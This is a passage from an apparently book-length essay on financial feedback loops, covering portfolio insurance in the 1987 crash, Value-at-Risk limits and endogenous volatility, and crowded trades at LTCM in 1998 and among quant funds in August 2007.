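Investors may also have mistaken portfolio insurers' purchases for informed buying as the market rose before the crash. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) models a market in which this mistake pushes prices too high, and prices fall when investors learn how much of the buying came from insurance. On this account, the crash was partly a correction of overpricing that the insurers' use of their risk model had helped cause.

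If misunderstanding was the problem, insurers could have announced their sales in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. The economist Merton Miller thought this might have brought buyers in sooner, according to the article *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*. But the Brady Commission found that before Monday, some traders already understood the insurers' position very well. They could see how far behind the insurers were on their selling, and sold first in order to buy back at lower prices. Announcing a sale helps only if enough of the people who hear about it are able and willing to buy.

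Kyle and Obizhaeva think the sales were large enough without any misunderstanding. In their view, economists had extrapolated estimates incorrectly from single shares to the whole market. They measure time by how often large independent decisions to buy or sell reach a market. By this measure, time runs about 225 times faster in the whole stock market than in the market for an ordinary share, so selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a day's volume in one share every day for 225 days.

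"Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes" estimated the effect of selling from about 400,000 orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005. Its formula predicts that the $13.75 billion that portfolio insurers sold over four days in October 1987 would lower prices by 16.8%, while the conventional rule predicts a fall of 0.63%. The Dow fell 32% between Wednesday morning and noon the following Tuesday.

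If the estimate is right, other causes account for a fall of about 18%, and the insurers' sales increased it to 32%. In the feedback formula for hedging, that corresponds to a $\lambda g$ of roughly 0.5, well above the values of 0.1 to 0.3 for ordinary shares in the 1990s. If the insurers had sold the full $20 billion to $30 billion, $\lambda g$ would have been between 0.7 and just over 1. The formula breaks down at 1, so the insurers' slowness may have prevented a worse crash.

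The estimate is rough. Kyle and Obizhaeva also tried the formula on other crashes. It came close for the forced sales by the French bank Société Générale in January 2008, predicting a fall of 10.8% when prices fell 9.4%. For October 1929 it predicted a fall of 46%, and prices fell 25%. For the morning of 22 October 1987, when the investor George Soros sold a large futures position, it predicted 6%, and prices fell 22%. With errors this large, the formula can show that the insurers' sales were big enough to matter, but not that they caused half of the crash.

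### Whether the model was to blame

MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as their main example of hedging that undermines the model behind it. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who works at an investment firm, also argues in his lecture *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023) that people who rely on a model with no crashes in it can cause a crash. He says in one place that the model's use amplified the 1987 crash, and in another that it led to the crash. The evidence from October supports amplification much better.

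Even if Monday's news was too thin to explain the fall, the fall need not have had anything to do with portfolio insurance, because sudden moves without news are common. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) reports that an individual share makes a jump of at least eight times its usual one-minute move about every day and a half, while a news item about the company appears only every three days. This counts against the idea that only news moves prices.

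Shiller doubts that the model changed behaviour much. Investors had been selling after losses long before anyone had an option formula, and the funds that bought portfolio insurance might have done something similar without the formula. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors had a policy of selling to stop losses, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Shiller's doubt raises the question that Biggs asks about any self-fulfilling prophecy, which is whether a different belief would have changed the outcome.

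The Brady Commission found that pension funds adopting portfolio insurance typically moved more of their money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. The assets in these programmes more than quadrupled during 1987. Without the model, the funds might still have sold in October, but they would probably have had fewer shares to sell. Shiller's percentages are also based on the number of institutions rather than on dollars.

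Shiller's own explanation is that investors were already thinking about a crash. About a third of individual investors and half of institutional ones told him that they had thought or talked about 1929 in the few days before 19 October. When he invited them to add news stories that had mattered to them that day, none of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions named the proposed takeover tax, which the commission had singled out as a trigger. Shiller suggests that fear of a crash may also have made portfolio insurance popular. If so, the same fear led to both the portfolio insurance sales and the panic, and it is hard to say how much of the fall each caused.

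The crash also reached countries where few investors used portfolio insurance. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20%. In local currency, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Markets with computer-directed trading fell less on average than those without it. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had followed world movements in earlier years, which had a much larger effect than trading rules or technology. Except for Japan's, which fell later, Asian markets began their steep decline on 19 October before New York opened.

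The order of events weakens the insurance account less than it seems to. Asian investors that Monday were trading for the first time since New York's Friday session, when the Dow lost 108 points, its largest one-day point drop until then, and insurers sold $2.1 billion of futures. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a survey of Japanese institutions by Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, found that the American fall was the main thing on respondents' minds. The survey didn't cover the Asian markets that fell before Japan's, so it can't show whether the same was true there. Roll's best predictor also fits both interpretations, because a market that usually follows the world will follow it down whether the fall started with bad news or with hedging in Chicago.

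Roll's comparison is harder to dismiss on the size of the falls. If hedging had doubled the American fall, the United States should have done worse than most other countries, but it did better. A defender of the hedging explanation could reply that shares elsewhere were harder to trade, so any wave of selling did more damage there. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that portfolio insurance is the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of events, but this is difficult to maintain for 19 markets at once. Wigmore (1998), in *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash*, gives a more believable account that combines panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions with portfolio insurance sales that overwhelmed the exchange's dealers.

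The model would have been wrong even without the insurers. In the month before the crash, volatility was about 1.35% a day, or 3% over five days. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies that other causes account for a fall of 18%, or six standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, a fall that large should never happen in the life of any market. The crash was partly ordinary model error, and the hedging probably made the error much larger.

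### The smile

Before the crash, options on a share index had nearly the same implied volatility at every strike price. Since then, puts with low strikes have had higher implied volatilities than options struck near the current price. The smile for share indexes therefore slopes mainly one way, and traders often call it a skew.

With the index at $100, a three-month put at $80 is worth 4 cents by the formula at a volatility of 20%. If the put's implied volatility is 30%, it costs 40 cents, ten times as much. A dealer who expects the index to crash to $70 in one quarter out of 28 needs about that much to break even. A dealer who thinks a crash is less likely might still charge 40 cents, as payment for the risk that a hedge in futures can't keep up with a sudden fall.

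The pronounced smile after October 1987 seems to reflect a change in what traders believed about the size of a one-day fall and their chances of hedging through it. The falsity of the Black–Scholes model does not explain the smile by itself. The model's assumption of small, continuous price moves had already failed in the crash of 1929, which every trader in the early 1980s could have known about. If false assumptions were enough to produce a smile, option prices should have shown a pronounced one before October 1987. Implied volatilities had differed across strikes in the 1870s too, as Mixon's old quotations show.

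Demand for puts may have changed as well. Rubinstein wrote soon after the crash that it had undermined two conditions that portfolio insurance needs, continuous prices and low trading costs. Most programmes had met their minimum returns, but many had done worse than their clients expected. He predicted that funds would rely less on imitating options through trading and more on buying real ones. Such purchases would have raised the price of low-strike puts even if nobody had changed their estimate of the odds of a crash. An option's price combines the expected loss with the payment for bearing the risk, so the smile alone can't show how much each contributes.

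Traders still use the formula to quote and compare prices, but they now enter a different volatility for each strike, which the theory behind it doesn't allow. If Kyle and Obizhaeva are roughly right, a dealer who sells the $80 put for 40 cents is charging partly for the risk that other people's hedging will again turn an 18% fall into a 32% one.

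## How shared Value-at-Risk limits change risk

Portfolio insurers sold in October 1987 because they were imitating a put option. A bank with a Value-at-Risk (VaR) limit isn't trying to imitate one, but the limit also forces it to sell after a turbulent fall in prices and lets it buy in calm markets. The use of VaR spread quickly. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, reviews the risk disclosures of large banks and securities firms every year. The share of these firms reporting VaR figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001, according to *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007).

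### The loop in calm markets and in a crisis

The bank in the earlier example holds $100 million of shares, with a measured volatility of 16% and a VaR limit of $2.3 million. If markets stay quiet and measured volatility falls to 10%, the VaR of those shares drops to about $1.5 million, and the traders can raise their holding to $160 million within the same limit. When many banks can buy more in this way, anyone who needs to sell quickly can find a buyer. Prices then move less, and the next calibration gives an even lower volatility.

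If volatility then returns to 16%, where it started, the bank has to sell $60 million of shares. It has probably lost money as well. If management sets the limit in proportion to capital and the bank has lost a quarter of its capital, it can hold only $75 million of shares and has to sell $85 million. Other banks are selling too, so the spiral of the 1998 example begins, and this time lost capital also tightens the limits.

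*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) compares the effect of shared Value-at-Risk limits to the wobbling of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London. When a gust of wind makes the bridge sway a little, the people on it shift their stance to keep their balance. Because they all feel the same sway, they shift together and push the bridge further, so it keeps wobbling after the wind has dropped. People walking independently would almost never fall into step by chance.

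Bank balance sheets seem to show the upward half of the loop. *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) plots two-year changes in Barclays' balance sheet between 1992 and 2010. The bank's assets sometimes grew by hundreds of billions of pounds, and its debt grew by almost exactly the same amounts. Its risk-weighted assets, which count each asset according to its measured risk, hardly changed. A bank that borrowed to buy more assets as measured risk fell would produce this pattern, but so would a bank that moved its money into assets that regulators classed as safe.

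### Volatility as a fixed point

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand turn the loop into a model with one risky asset and two groups of investors. The banks are risk-neutral, which means that they want the highest expected return and don't care how uncertain it is. Any retreat from risk must therefore come from their VaR limit,

$$\alpha\,\sigma D \le V,$$

where $D$ is the value of their holding, $\sigma$ is the asset's volatility, $V$ is their capital, and $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations of loss that the capital has to cover. As long as the asset is expected to earn more than the interest rate, the banks want more of it, so they go right up to the limit and hold $D = V/(\alpha\sigma)$.

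The other group are value investors, such as households and pension funds, who buy when the price $P$ is below their own valuation and sell when it is above. Their demand is

$$y = \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,(z - \ln P),$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of their valuation and $\delta$ measures the size of the group. All the news in the model arrives as random changes in $z$. Without banks the price would follow $z$, with a volatility of $\eta\sigma_z$, which Danielsson and colleagues call the fundamental volatility.

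Purchases have to match sales, so $D + y = 0$, and the price is

$$\ln P = z + \frac{\sigma V}{\alpha\delta}.$$

The second term is the premium that the banks' buying adds. Good news raises $z$ and the price, the banks make a profit, their capital changes the premium, and the price moves again. Adding up these effects gives

$$\sigma = \eta\sigma_z + \frac{V}{\alpha^2\delta}\left(\sigma + V\frac{d\sigma}{dV}\right).$$

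Volatility is on both sides because the banks' belief about it determines how much they hold, and their trading then helps determine what it is. An equilibrium is a fixed point, at which belief and outcome agree for every level of capital. Danielsson and colleagues find a single formula that satisfies this condition:

$$\sigma(V) = \eta\sigma_z\; w\, e^{-w}\, \mathrm{Ei}(w), \qquad w = \frac{\alpha^2\delta}{V}.$$

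Here $w$ is the size of the value investors relative to the banks, and $\mathrm{Ei}$ is the exponential integral, a standard function that mathematical software can evaluate. With a fundamental volatility of 40%, $\alpha = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, as in their own illustrations, the formula gives:

| Banks' capital V | w | Volatility | Holding that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 11% | 35 |
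| 12.5 | 1 | 28% | 9.0 |
| 4.2 | 3 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 45% | 0.6 |
| none | | 40% | none |

Suppose losses reduce capital from 12.5 to 4.2. If volatility had stayed at 28%, the permitted holding would have fallen by two-thirds, to 3.0. Because volatility doubles, the permitted holding falls to 1.4. This cut might look like a loss of nerve, although the bankers in this model are indifferent to risk throughout. In this range they also sell when the price falls and buy when it rises, as the portfolio insurers did.

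### Why volatility peaks at low capital

With no capital, the banks hold nothing and volatility is at its fundamental level. As they gain capital, they become large enough to move the price, and the premium grows with each profit and shrinks with each loss. This amplifies the effect of news. Volatility peaks at 59%, when capital is just above 4.

Volatility is below 40% when capital is above about 9. Danielsson and colleagues explain that well-capitalised banks are far enough from their limits to absorb other people's risk. It also follows from the algebra that volatility at these levels falls so fast as capital grows that the premium $\sigma V/(\alpha\delta)$ shrinks after good news and grows after bad news, which cushions the effect of both.

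This calm half of the curve depends on how the value investors behave. Their demand has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so they trade more readily against a wrong price when volatility is low. Danielsson and colleagues chose that form partly because it makes the equations solvable. If the value investors' response didn't depend on volatility, the premium would be proportional to $V/\sigma$. It would then grow whenever capital rose and volatility fell, and even well-capitalised banks would amplify the news. The formula also reaches zero at a capital of about 34 and turns negative beyond that, so it can't be taken literally for banks with very high capital. The result that low capital makes markets more volatile is less fragile, because the banks' forced trades cause that volatility.

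With several assets, the limit also creates correlation. Suppose the news about two assets is unrelated. A loss on the first reduces the banks' capital, so they have to sell some of both, and the price of the second falls too. For the parameters in the table, the two-asset version of the formula gives a correlation of 0.38 when capital is 4.2 and 0.12 when it is 1.25. At a capital of 12.5 the correlation is −0.35, because a gain on one asset shrinks the premium on both. A risk manager who measured the correlation when capital was plentiful would conclude that each asset hedges the other, but would lose that protection when the banks were short of capital.

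The model reproduces some patterns economists already knew. After prices fall, the volatility of a share index tends to rise more than that of single shares. In the model, this happens because correlations also rise, so spreading money across shares reduces risk less. Options on the asset also have a skew like the one that appeared after 1987, because the price and the banks' capital tend to fall together. But Danielsson and colleagues calibrated the parameters only roughly instead of estimating them from data. These matches show that the mechanism could be at work, although other explanations fit the same patterns.

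### Correct beliefs and misspecified ones

The banks in this model know the whole volatility curve, including their own effect on it. At a capital of 4.2, they correctly expect volatility of 59%, but they sell anyway because the limit requires it. Feedback can therefore make a market much more volatile even when the banks' risk model is correct, and better forecasts would not remove the extra volatility.

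Real banks' risk models are misspecified when they estimate risk from past prices as if the banks' own trading did not affect it. Suppose volatility has been 28% for a year and then rises to 59%. After ten days, a bank that gives equal weight to the last 250 days will typically estimate 30%. RiskMetrics, the system popularized by J.P. Morgan, reduces the weight by 6% for each day further back, and its estimate would be about 45%. With capital at 4.2, the first bank could hold 2.8, twice what its limit would permit at the true volatility. The delay has a benefit, because a bank that is slow to detect the rise in volatility is also slow to join the selling. An earlier model by the same three economists, from 2004, had banks that estimated risk from past prices in this way.

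A bank can also estimate the 59% correctly but mistake it for a property of the asset. In the model, the figure would return to 28% if the banks regained their capital.

Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, concludes that perceived and actual risk usually move in opposite directions, so risk models are wrong both before and after a crisis. As a bubble grows, prices climb steadily and perceived risk falls, but actual risk rises because prices have further to fall. When the bubble bursts, the models react to the large price moves and perceived risk rises sharply, just as the danger is passing.

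He illustrates this with a hypothetical bubble. Nobody can observe actual risk directly, so he can argue for the negative relationship but not measure it. The relationship is also more plausible over long horizons than short ones. Midway through a bubble, a model may correctly forecast that tomorrow will be quiet while missing a high chance of a crash within two years. The one-day forecast is the relevant one for a trader's daily limit, but a bank's survival depends on the risk over the longer period.

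Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin criticised this way of modelling risk before anyone had worked out a theory of the feedback. Daníelsson, whose comparison of risk managers with meteorologists draws on their work, summarises their complaint that risk managers think they are playing a "game against nature", in which only one player makes decisions and nature doesn't react. In Morris and Shin (1999), *Risk Management with Interdependent Choice*, the danger comes from the other players. When one trader tries to exit a position, the others have more reason to exit too.

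For example, suppose a position will be worth $100 if the other holders keep theirs and $80 if they sell first, and a trader can sell now for $95. The trader should hold only if the chance that the others sell is below one in four. A trader who estimates that chance using price data from a period when nobody sold will get zero. The true chance depends on what the other holders believe about one another, which past prices don't record. Morris and Shin think this omission is most dangerous when conventional wisdom has convinced traders that a position is attractive.

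### Self-fulfilling risk panics

In the Danielsson model, volatility changes only when the banks' capital does. In *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics*, Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop (2010) ask whether volatility could jump without any such cause. The VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options, more than quadrupled after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and it tripled during the euro-area debt crisis of 2010. Yet mortgage losses had been building up for at least a year before Lehman failed, and investors had long known about Greece's debts.

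Their explanation needs only a price that depends on risk. In the simplest case,

$$Q_t = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{Risk}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}_t = \mathrm{var}_t(Q_{t+1}),$$

where $Q_t$ is today's price, $\lambda_1$ is negative, and risk is the variance of tomorrow's price. Tomorrow's price will follow the same rule, so

$$\mathrm{Risk}_t = \lambda_1^2\,\mathrm{var}_t(\mathrm{Risk}_{t+1}).$$

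Risk today depends on how uncertain people are about risk tomorrow. If everyone is sure there will never be any risk, there is none, but other beliefs also satisfy the equation.

Suppose an asset's price is 100 minus half the risk investors expect, and everyone can see a number $S$ that is unrelated to the asset. Each day $S$ shrinks to about 71% of its value, plus a random shock from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If investors ignore $S$, the price stays at 100. If they all believe that risk equals $2S^2 + 2$, the price becomes $99 - S^2$, and the variance of tomorrow's price is exactly the $2S^2 + 2$ they expected. The price is then 99 with a standard deviation of 1.4 when $S$ is 0, and 90 with a standard deviation of 4.5 when $S$ is 3.

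A risk panic is a switch from the first set of beliefs to the second. The number that investors watch may be something that really matters, such as banks' net worth or Greek debt, and prices fall further if that number is already bad when the switch happens. Bacchetta and colleagues think this fits the two stages of the financial crisis, in which banks' losses mounted from mid-2007 and the full panic came more than a year later.

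Bacchetta and colleagues name VaR limits as one reason a price might depend on forecast risk, though for simplicity the investors in their model just dislike variance. Widespread use of risk limits would then make panics possible as well as deeper. Both sets of beliefs are correct once people hold them. Investors can also understand why, so a panic of this kind would not meet Biggs's second condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

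The theory doesn't predict when a panic will start or which number investors will focus on. The evidence for it is mostly that the known bad news looks too small to explain a panic, and that depends on how much amplification you assume. In the Danielsson model, volatility also rises from 11% to 59%, but only after the banks have lost four-fifths of their capital.

### How much VaR forecasts vary

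In Daníelsson's survey of the 1990s, the bell-curve model's ratio of actual to predicted breaches ranged from 0.37 to 2.18. The survey also covered a model with fatter tails and two methods that work directly from the distribution of past returns. All of them overstated the risk of American government bonds and understated that of Microsoft shares. Daníelsson points out that these were off-the-shelf models and that a skilled risk manager could do better with a particular portfolio.

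At least some of the error does not come from feedback. For the S&P 500, the bell-curve model scored 1.46 when Daníelsson estimated it from the previous 300 days and 0.91 when he used 2,000 days. Both scores come from the same decade of prices, including any feedback in them, so the difference must come from the choice of window. Forced selling is also hard to blame for the error on the bonds, since losses exceeded the forecast less often than the model predicted.

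The feedback loop depends more on how much VaR forecasts move than on whether they are right on average. With 300 days of data, the bell-curve model's VaR for the S&P 500 varied between 1.05% and 7.52% of the holding. A fixed dollar limit would therefore have allowed a holding about seven times as large on the calmest day as on the most turbulent. Historical simulation, which reads the VaR off the worst past returns, varied only between 1.9% and 2.7% when it used 2,000 days of data. A bank's choice of model therefore affects how strongly the bank will amplify a shock, even if the models do equally well in a backtest.

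Whether banks use the same risk model also matters. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Model risk of risk models* that different risk models give similar readings in calm periods but disagree much more when markets are in distress. Banks with different models might then cut their holdings by different amounts or on different days, which would spread out the selling.

### How similar were the banks?

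The economist Philippe Jorion doubts that VaR limits caused much forced selling. His main test case is 1998, when regulators had just begun to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. He argues that if one bank wants to sell what another wants to buy, they can trade with each other without moving the price. Forced selling can therefore feed on itself only if banks start with similar positions.

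In Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, the most persuasive argument concerns speed. Leaving aside an extra charge for the risks of individual securities, the new rule set required capital at

$$\max\left(k \times \text{average VaR over the last 60 days},\ \text{yesterday's VaR}\right),$$

with $k$ at least 3. Yesterday's figure takes over only if it is more than 3.1 times its earlier level. The rules also required about a year of data, which excluded fast-moving estimates such as RiskMetrics. With the fastest weighting that they did allow, one day's price move would have to reach about 33 standard deviations before yesterday's VaR counted. Jorion calculates that even with the most responsive of three permitted methods, the charge on a constant holding of American shares peaked only at the end of November 1998, after the crisis was over. Most banks also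 had far more capital than the rule demanded.

That is strong evidence that the capital rule itself didn't force banks to sell in the summer of 1998. It is weaker evidence about the limits that banks impose on their own traders. Danielsson and colleagues reply that banks will keep using a VaR-type formula to allocate capital to traders, whatever the capital rule is. Jorion has a partial answer, because regulators required banks to use the same VaR model for management decisions as for the capital charge. But the 60-day average applied only to the charge, so a trader's limit could follow the daily VaR, which moved faster.

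Jorion also looked for signs that banks held similar positions. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien had obtained confidential daily trading results for six American commercial banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Jorion reports that the average correlation between the banks' results was only 0.17 (0.12 in his earlier article), though it doubled for results measured over five days. If the banks had all held much the same assets, their gains and losses should have coincided far more often.

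Those daily results include fees and profits from dealing with customers, which could hide some similarity in the positions. They also average a few months of crisis with a much longer calm period, while the theory predicts that correlation rises only when capital is short. The doubling over five days suggests that daily figures understate the connection, but 0.34 is still far below the correlation that identical portfolios would produce.

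Berkowitz and O'Brien also found that the banks' VaR figures were too high. For four of the six banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on one day in a hundred. The feedback loop can still operate, because a VaR that is twice as high as it should be still doubles when measured volatility doubles. Losses exceeded VaR on only a few days, most of them between August and October 1998, as one would expect in turbulent markets with or without forced selling.

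For his own test, Jorion collected the quarterly risk charges of eleven large American banks from 1998 to 2003. If the banks held similar assets under similar limits, their charges should have risen and fallen together. The correlation between changes in two banks' charges averaged −0.033, and only one of the 55 pairs had a correlation statistically distinguishable from zero. The average of the eleven changes had a standard deviation of 7.8% a quarter. It would have been 29.9% if the charges had moved in perfect step, and 10.2% if they had been unrelated. In the third quarter of 1998, when the loop should have been at its strongest, the banks' total charge rose by only 4.5%.

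This last figure is hard to interpret because a bank that obeys a binding VaR limit keeps its VaR from rising. If volatility rises by half and the charge by 4.5%, the bank must have cut its holdings by about 30%, leaving aside the smoothing in the charge. The bank in the opening example would report an unchanged VaR after selling $60 million of shares. Jorion concedes that perhaps volatility went up and banks cut their positions. The low correlations are harder to reconcile with the theory, though quarterly figures can miss a two-week wave of selling, and the eleven banks don't include the hedge funds and independent investment banks trading in the same markets.

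Jorion also disputes that markets had become more dangerous as VaR spread. He counts five months in the 1990s in which American shares fell by more than 5%, against nine in the 1980s. Supporters of the theory can accept this count, because the loop is supposed to make ordinary periods calmer and crises worse, and the worse crises may not appear in a given decade. Though sceptical about feedback, Jorion also criticises the models. He writes in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009) that 2007 and 2008 exposed "serious deficiencies" in them, and he lists among the causes the risk that assets become hard to sell.

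Direct records of positions would be stronger evidence than correlations of profits. Laura Kodres and Matthew Pritsker studied daily changes in large institutions' positions in American futures, and Jorion reports that the average correlation between these changes was close to zero within each type of institution, such as commercial banks or hedge funds. But their study appeared in 1996, when VaR limits were still new. The banks' positions from 1998 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the total charge barely moved because the banks' risk changed little or because they had already sold.

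## Crowded trades and correlations that fail together

Jorion argued that forced selling can feed on itself only if the sellers start with similar positions. When they do, the selling can also make the prices of otherwise unrelated assets fall together, as in the two-asset version of the Danielsson model. Diversified investors can then lose on all their holdings at once.

### One fund, two assets and a forced sale

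Suppose a fund owns $50 million of shares in a Norwegian fish farm and $50 million of bonds from a Texas hospital. It has $10 million of its own money and has borrowed $90 million, so its leverage is 10, and its lenders allow at most 12. Disease then kills many of the fish, and the shares fall 10%. The fund's assets are now worth $95 million, its own money has halved to $5 million, and its leverage is 19. It has to sell $35 million of assets to bring its leverage down to 12.

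If the fund sells both assets in proportion, $18.4 million of the sales are hospital bonds. If each $10 million of sales lowers an asset's price by 1%, the bonds fall by 1.8%, although nothing has happened at the hospital. The lower prices cost the fund another $1 million or so, which forces it to sell about $11.5 million more.

If the shares had fallen by only 3%, leverage would have stayed below 12 and the bonds would not have moved. A risk manager with data from a period of small losses would therefore measure a correlation of zero.

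Cont and Wagalath (2015), in *Risk management for whales*, give a general formula for this effect. Let $\Lambda$ be the fraction by which an asset's price would fall if the fund sold its whole position, and let $f$ be the percentage of its holdings that the fund sells for each 1% it loses. For two unrelated assets of equal volatility, held in equal amounts, the returns are

$$r_A = n_A + x(n_A+n_B), \qquad r_B = n_B + x(n_A+n_B), \qquad x = \tfrac12 f\Lambda,$$

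where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the returns that news alone would have caused. Both assets now respond to both pieces of news, and their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{2x(1+x)}{1+2x(1+x)}.$$

Losses enter through $f$, which is zero until they reach the point where the fund has to sell. The fund's size enters through $\Lambda$. If each asset has a volatility of 20% without forced sales, and the fund sells 5% of its holdings for each 1% it loses, the formula gives:

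| Price fall if the fund sold everything | Correlation | Volatility of each asset | Volatility of the fund's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 4% | 0.18 | 22% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 32% | 28% |

In the last row, holding two assets instead of one hardly reduces risk. The formula also leaves out later rounds of selling, such as the $11.5 million in the example. Some of the effect can occur without losses. Cont and Wagalath (2016) show that a large fund's ordinary rebalancing can make unrelated assets correlated.

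When several funds own the same assets, their values of $\Lambda$ add up. Together, ten funds that could each move prices by 2% have the same effect as one that could move them by 20%. If a risk manager at one of the ten allowed only for that fund's own sales, they would expect a correlation of about 0.1, but it will be 0.6 if all ten have to sell.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in February 1994 under the bond trader John Meriwether. Its partners included Myron Scholes and the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son. By August 1997 it managed $126 billion of assets, of which only $6.7 billion was its own capital.

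LTCM looked for similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the prices to converge. For example, the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of a single group 60 to 40, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more, relative to Shell's, than that split implied.

Such trades had little to do with one another, and in five years of data the correlations between LTCM's positions were typically 0.1 or lower. The fund used about 0.3 in its risk analyses to be safe, according to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a chapter based largely on interviews with the partners and other traders. The fund's model predicted annual volatility of 14.5%, and the actual figure was 11%. The partners also tested the portfolio against events such as a stock market crash and an Italian default. This record doesn't fit the popular story that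 they trusted their model blindly.

In August 1998 the correlations jumped to around 0.7, and LTCM lost 44% of its capital in a month. Higher correlations explain only part of that loss. If the fund had consisted of thirteen equal positions (it had thirteen major ones), raising every correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased its volatility from 14.5% to about 21% a year, or 6% a month. A 44% loss would still have been more than seven standard deviations. The individual positions must also have moved much further than the model implied. Forced selling can cause both the larger moves and the higher correlations, since volatility and correlation rise together in the two-asset formula.

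MacKenzie's explanation is that imitators had built up a "superportfolio" of positions that overlapped with LTCM's. Some had copied the models as well as the trades. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, remembered less skilled traders watching what Meriwether's group at Salomon Brothers bought, then adjusting their own models until the models also showed a profit in buying it. After LTCM became famous, a new fund raised $700 million in one month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Costas Kaplanis, who became Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that many of these positions had become "consensus trades".

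At first the imitators probably helped LTCM, because their purchases made prices converge faster. MacKenzie suggests that one of the fund's bets may have been self-fulfilling. Traders bought Italian government bonds because they expected Italy to join the euro, and the resulting lower interest costs helped Italy qualify.

The selling began in July 1998, when Salomon closed its American arbitrage desk. The colleagues who sold off its positions were not accountable for the losses, so they sold fast. Russia defaulted on 17 August, and traders with losses there sold other assets to raise cash. Some had hit their VaR limits. Others had managers who could not tolerate the losses, as at a large British bank that abandoned a position LTCM and Salomon also held.

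In September the fund's own troubles moved prices. The fund held a small amount of hurricane bonds, and their price fell 20% on the day news of its August loss leaked, even though hurricanes had become no more likely. Fourteen banks eventually put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a sudden liquidation.

The main rival explanation is a flight to quality, in which frightened investors everywhere paid more for safe assets that were easy to sell. MacKenzie tests the two explanations with swap spreads, the gap between the fixed interest rate on a swap contract and the yield on a government bond. A flight to quality should have widened this gap in every country, whereas the unwinding of the superportfolio should have widened it most where LTCM had bet that it would narrow.

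| | LTCM's bet | Average spread, June–July 1998 (percentage points) | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| United States | Narrowing | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| France | Widening | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The British and American figures fit the superportfolio account well. The comparison between France and Japan is less clear, because the French spread rose by less than the Japanese spread in absolute terms but by more in proportion. MacKenzie found price data for nine of the thirteen major positions. All nine moved as the account predicts, and five of them moved in ways that a flight to quality does not explain.

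These data came from LTCM's successor fund. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie uses LTCM's own portfolio as a stand-in. By September, however, traders were also selling whatever they thought LTCM owned, which would produce the same pattern even without imitators. The test is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of ownership on prices than for an effect of copying.

The attacks of September 2001 also caused a flight to quality, yet the successor fund, which held similar positions, roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees guessed that the capital in such trades was by then perhaps a tenth of what it had been. But the fund also had much less leverage, so the comparison can't separate the effects of crowding and borrowing.

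### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Some hedge funds use computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If both sides are worth the same, a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on the fund. The fund then appears to hold many small, separate bets. In the second week of August 2007, many of these funds lost heavily at the same time.

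The funds keep their holdings secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it gives share $i$ the weight

$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}(R_i - R_m),$$

where $N$ is the number of shares, $R_i$ is the share's return on the previous day and $R_m$ is the average return. It buys the previous day's losers, sells the winners and profits if prices bounce back.

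Before trading costs, the strategy's simulated profit fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo put this down partly to competition from the growing number of funds. By their calculation, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 in 2007 to earn what it could with leverage of 2 in 1998. The strategy's popularity therefore made it more dangerous, because more funds held similar shares and each had a reason to borrow more.

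| August 2007 | Return at the minimum leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the previous year's volatility. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday and fell by about 3% on the Thursday.

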